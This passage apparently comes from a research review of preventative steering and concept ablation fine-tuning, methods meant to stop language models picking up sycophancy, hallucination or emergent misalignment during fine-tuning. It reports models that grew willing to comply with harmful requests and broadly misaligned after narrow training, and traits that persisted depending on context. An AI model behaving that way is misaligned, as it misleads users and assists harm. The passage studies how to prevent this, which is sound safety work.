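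Chen and Arditi (2025), in *Follow-up Experiments on Preventative Steering*, found a smaller loss when they taught Qwen2.5-7B 1,000 true facts about recent events. Learning new facts made the model more likely to hallucinate, presumably because it got used to stating things it had not known. Preventative steering strong enough to offset this increase reduced the model's accuracy on the new facts from 93% to 79%. Subtracting the vector after training instead, while the model wrote its answers, reduced accuracy to 37% and also damaged general knowledge, which preventative steering left intact.

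They also steered models during training on correct medical answers, which do not encourage sycophancy or hallucination. Scores for both traits fell from their original levels to about zero. This is the result expected from the worked example, because if the text requires no increase in the trait, training changes the weights to cancel the added vector.

Preventative steering failed badly in reinforcement learning. Kaczér and colleagues trained a smaller Qwen model on mathematics problems, which raised its accuracy from 66% to 91% without steering. When they added a weak "evil" vector during training, accuracy stayed at 66%, and with a strong one it fell to 38%. One likely reason is that in reinforcement learning the model learns from its own attempts, and a steered model may produce few good ones. What it learns while steered may also not suit the model once the vector is removed.

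The method is also less reliable for some traits than for others. Grant and colleagues trained models on hallucinated answers, and steering reduced the hallucination rating only from 99.3 to 86.0 in Qwen2.5-7B and from 99.2 to 98.5 in a smaller Qwen3 model. Chen and Arditi had more success, but they steered every layer instead of one and trained on true facts.

### Side effects on refusal

General-knowledge tests can miss side effects on safety. In *Safety Side Effects of Preventative Persona Steering*, Tang, Murillo and colleagues (2026) trained three models on sycophantic or hallucinated answers while adding the steering vector for the same trait at one layer. They then tested whether the models would comply with harmful requests. The table gives results for the models trained on hallucinated answers, with no steering and with the strongest steering.

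| Model | Harmful requests that succeeded | Hallucination after strongest steering |
|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.0% → 22.0% | 94.6% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 72.3% → 4.4% | 77.3% |
| Qwen2.5-14B | 91.2% → 6.3% | 70.0% |

The hallucination vector therefore had a much larger effect on refusals than on hallucination. The models had become very willing to help with harmful requests after training on the hallucinated answers, and the steering may mostly have prevented that change. This side effect is welcome, but it means the intervention was not specific to hallucination.

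The sycophancy vector had smaller and less consistent effects. In Llama, the success rate of harmful requests on the same test rose from 8.2% to 11.9%, while compliance with unsafe prompts on another test fell from 8.5% to about 6.5%. In Qwen2.5-14B, the success rate on the first test did not change overall, but compliance on the second rose from 42% to 59%. Scores for coherence and general knowledge did not reveal these changes. Each result comes from a single training run, so the small differences may be noise, though the 17-point rise is less likely to be.

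After preventative steering, the model still showed some evil, but most of it disappeared when Grant and colleagues changed the standing instructions between training and testing. The model had tied part of the trait to the setting in which it was trained, so a low evil rating in one setting may not hold in others.

### Deleting a direction during fine-tuning

Casademunt and colleagues (2025) introduced concept ablation fine-tuning. They compare activations before and after an ordinary fine-tuning run, break the difference into components, and have a person or another model read examples to decide which components represent the unwanted concept. They then repeat the fine-tuning while deleting those components from the activations, and test the finished model without the deletion.

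The filter in the simulations by Fel and colleagues worked in much the same way, and the network rebuilt the deleted feature elsewhere because its task rewarded the feature. Concept ablation is more likely to work when the model can fit the training data without the unwanted concept, as when a model learns to write insecure code without becoming malicious in general.

In the original experiments, concept ablation cut the emergent misalignment caused by insecure code about tenfold in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model and about sixfold in a Mistral model, as recounted in *Transplanting, inverting, and preventing a misalignment persona* (Drake and Eberstadt, 2026).

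A later comparison was less favourable to concept ablation. In *Inoculation Adapters*, Riché, Tan and colleagues (2026) tested several methods in nine experiments where the data taught both a wanted and an unwanted trait, such as answering in French and giving dangerous advice. They chose this design because a method that blocks all learning would also prevent misalignment, and so would look successful. On average, preventative steering struck a better balance between keeping the wanted trait and suppressing the unwanted one than concept ablation did. However, the results varied widely between experiments. The comparison was also not an exact replication, because they took their directions from a model trained only on the unwanted trait.

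In *Emergent Misalignment Recruits a Pre-existing Persona Subspace*, Nadaf (2026) had Qwen2.5-14B read identical answers after being told that the speaker was either reckless or cautious, and used the differences in activation to find a small set of directions. Deleting these directions while the model learned from bad advice reduced broadly misaligned answers from 27.7% to zero, but it also blocked learning of the narrow behaviour in the training data. Deleting the same number of random directions changed nothing, so deletion didn't block learning in general.

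Adding the same directions to the untrained model made up to 45.4% of its answers misaligned, so they can cause the behaviour. When Nadaf deleted the directions from the gradient of the weights instead of from the activations, 26.6% of answers were misaligned, almost the same as without the deletion. Grant and colleagues similarly found that removing one component of the gradient hardly slows the learning of a trait.

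Drake and Eberstadt report that when they steered a Qwen model away from a misaligned persona while training it on bad medical advice, misaligned answers rose from about 24% to about 50%. The result held in three training runs, and steering along random directions did not cause the increase. They take this apparent failure as a warning that removing an unwanted direction during training can backfire.

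The worked example suggests a simpler explanation. Subtracting a vector during training pushes the weights to produce more of it, and the excess remains when the subtraction stops. Deleting the vector's direction doesn't have this effect, because whatever the weights add along it is removed before it can affect the loss. If this explanation is right, the experiment supports the reasoning behind preventative steering but is only weak evidence against concept ablation. It is still a practical warning, because many people would first try steering away from a bad trait during training.

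Concept ablation also leaves evidence of the training in the activations. *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences* (2025) tried to remove the traces of narrow training by deleting one direction at the middle layer throughout fine-tuning. The traces weakened only modestly, and substantial ones remained in every model. Deleting one direction during training therefore doesn't prevent related changes elsewhere. The remaining traces aren't evidence that the model kept an unwanted trait, because they reflect what it was trained on.

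Removing the directions after training may be harder still. Nadaf tried three ways of editing them out of the weights, but the disposition survived each time. In the clearest case, about 97% of the structure that carried the misalignment re-formed in the space the edit had cleared. The preventative steering experiments are more encouraging because they reduced an established trait by training the model further rather than by editing its weights.
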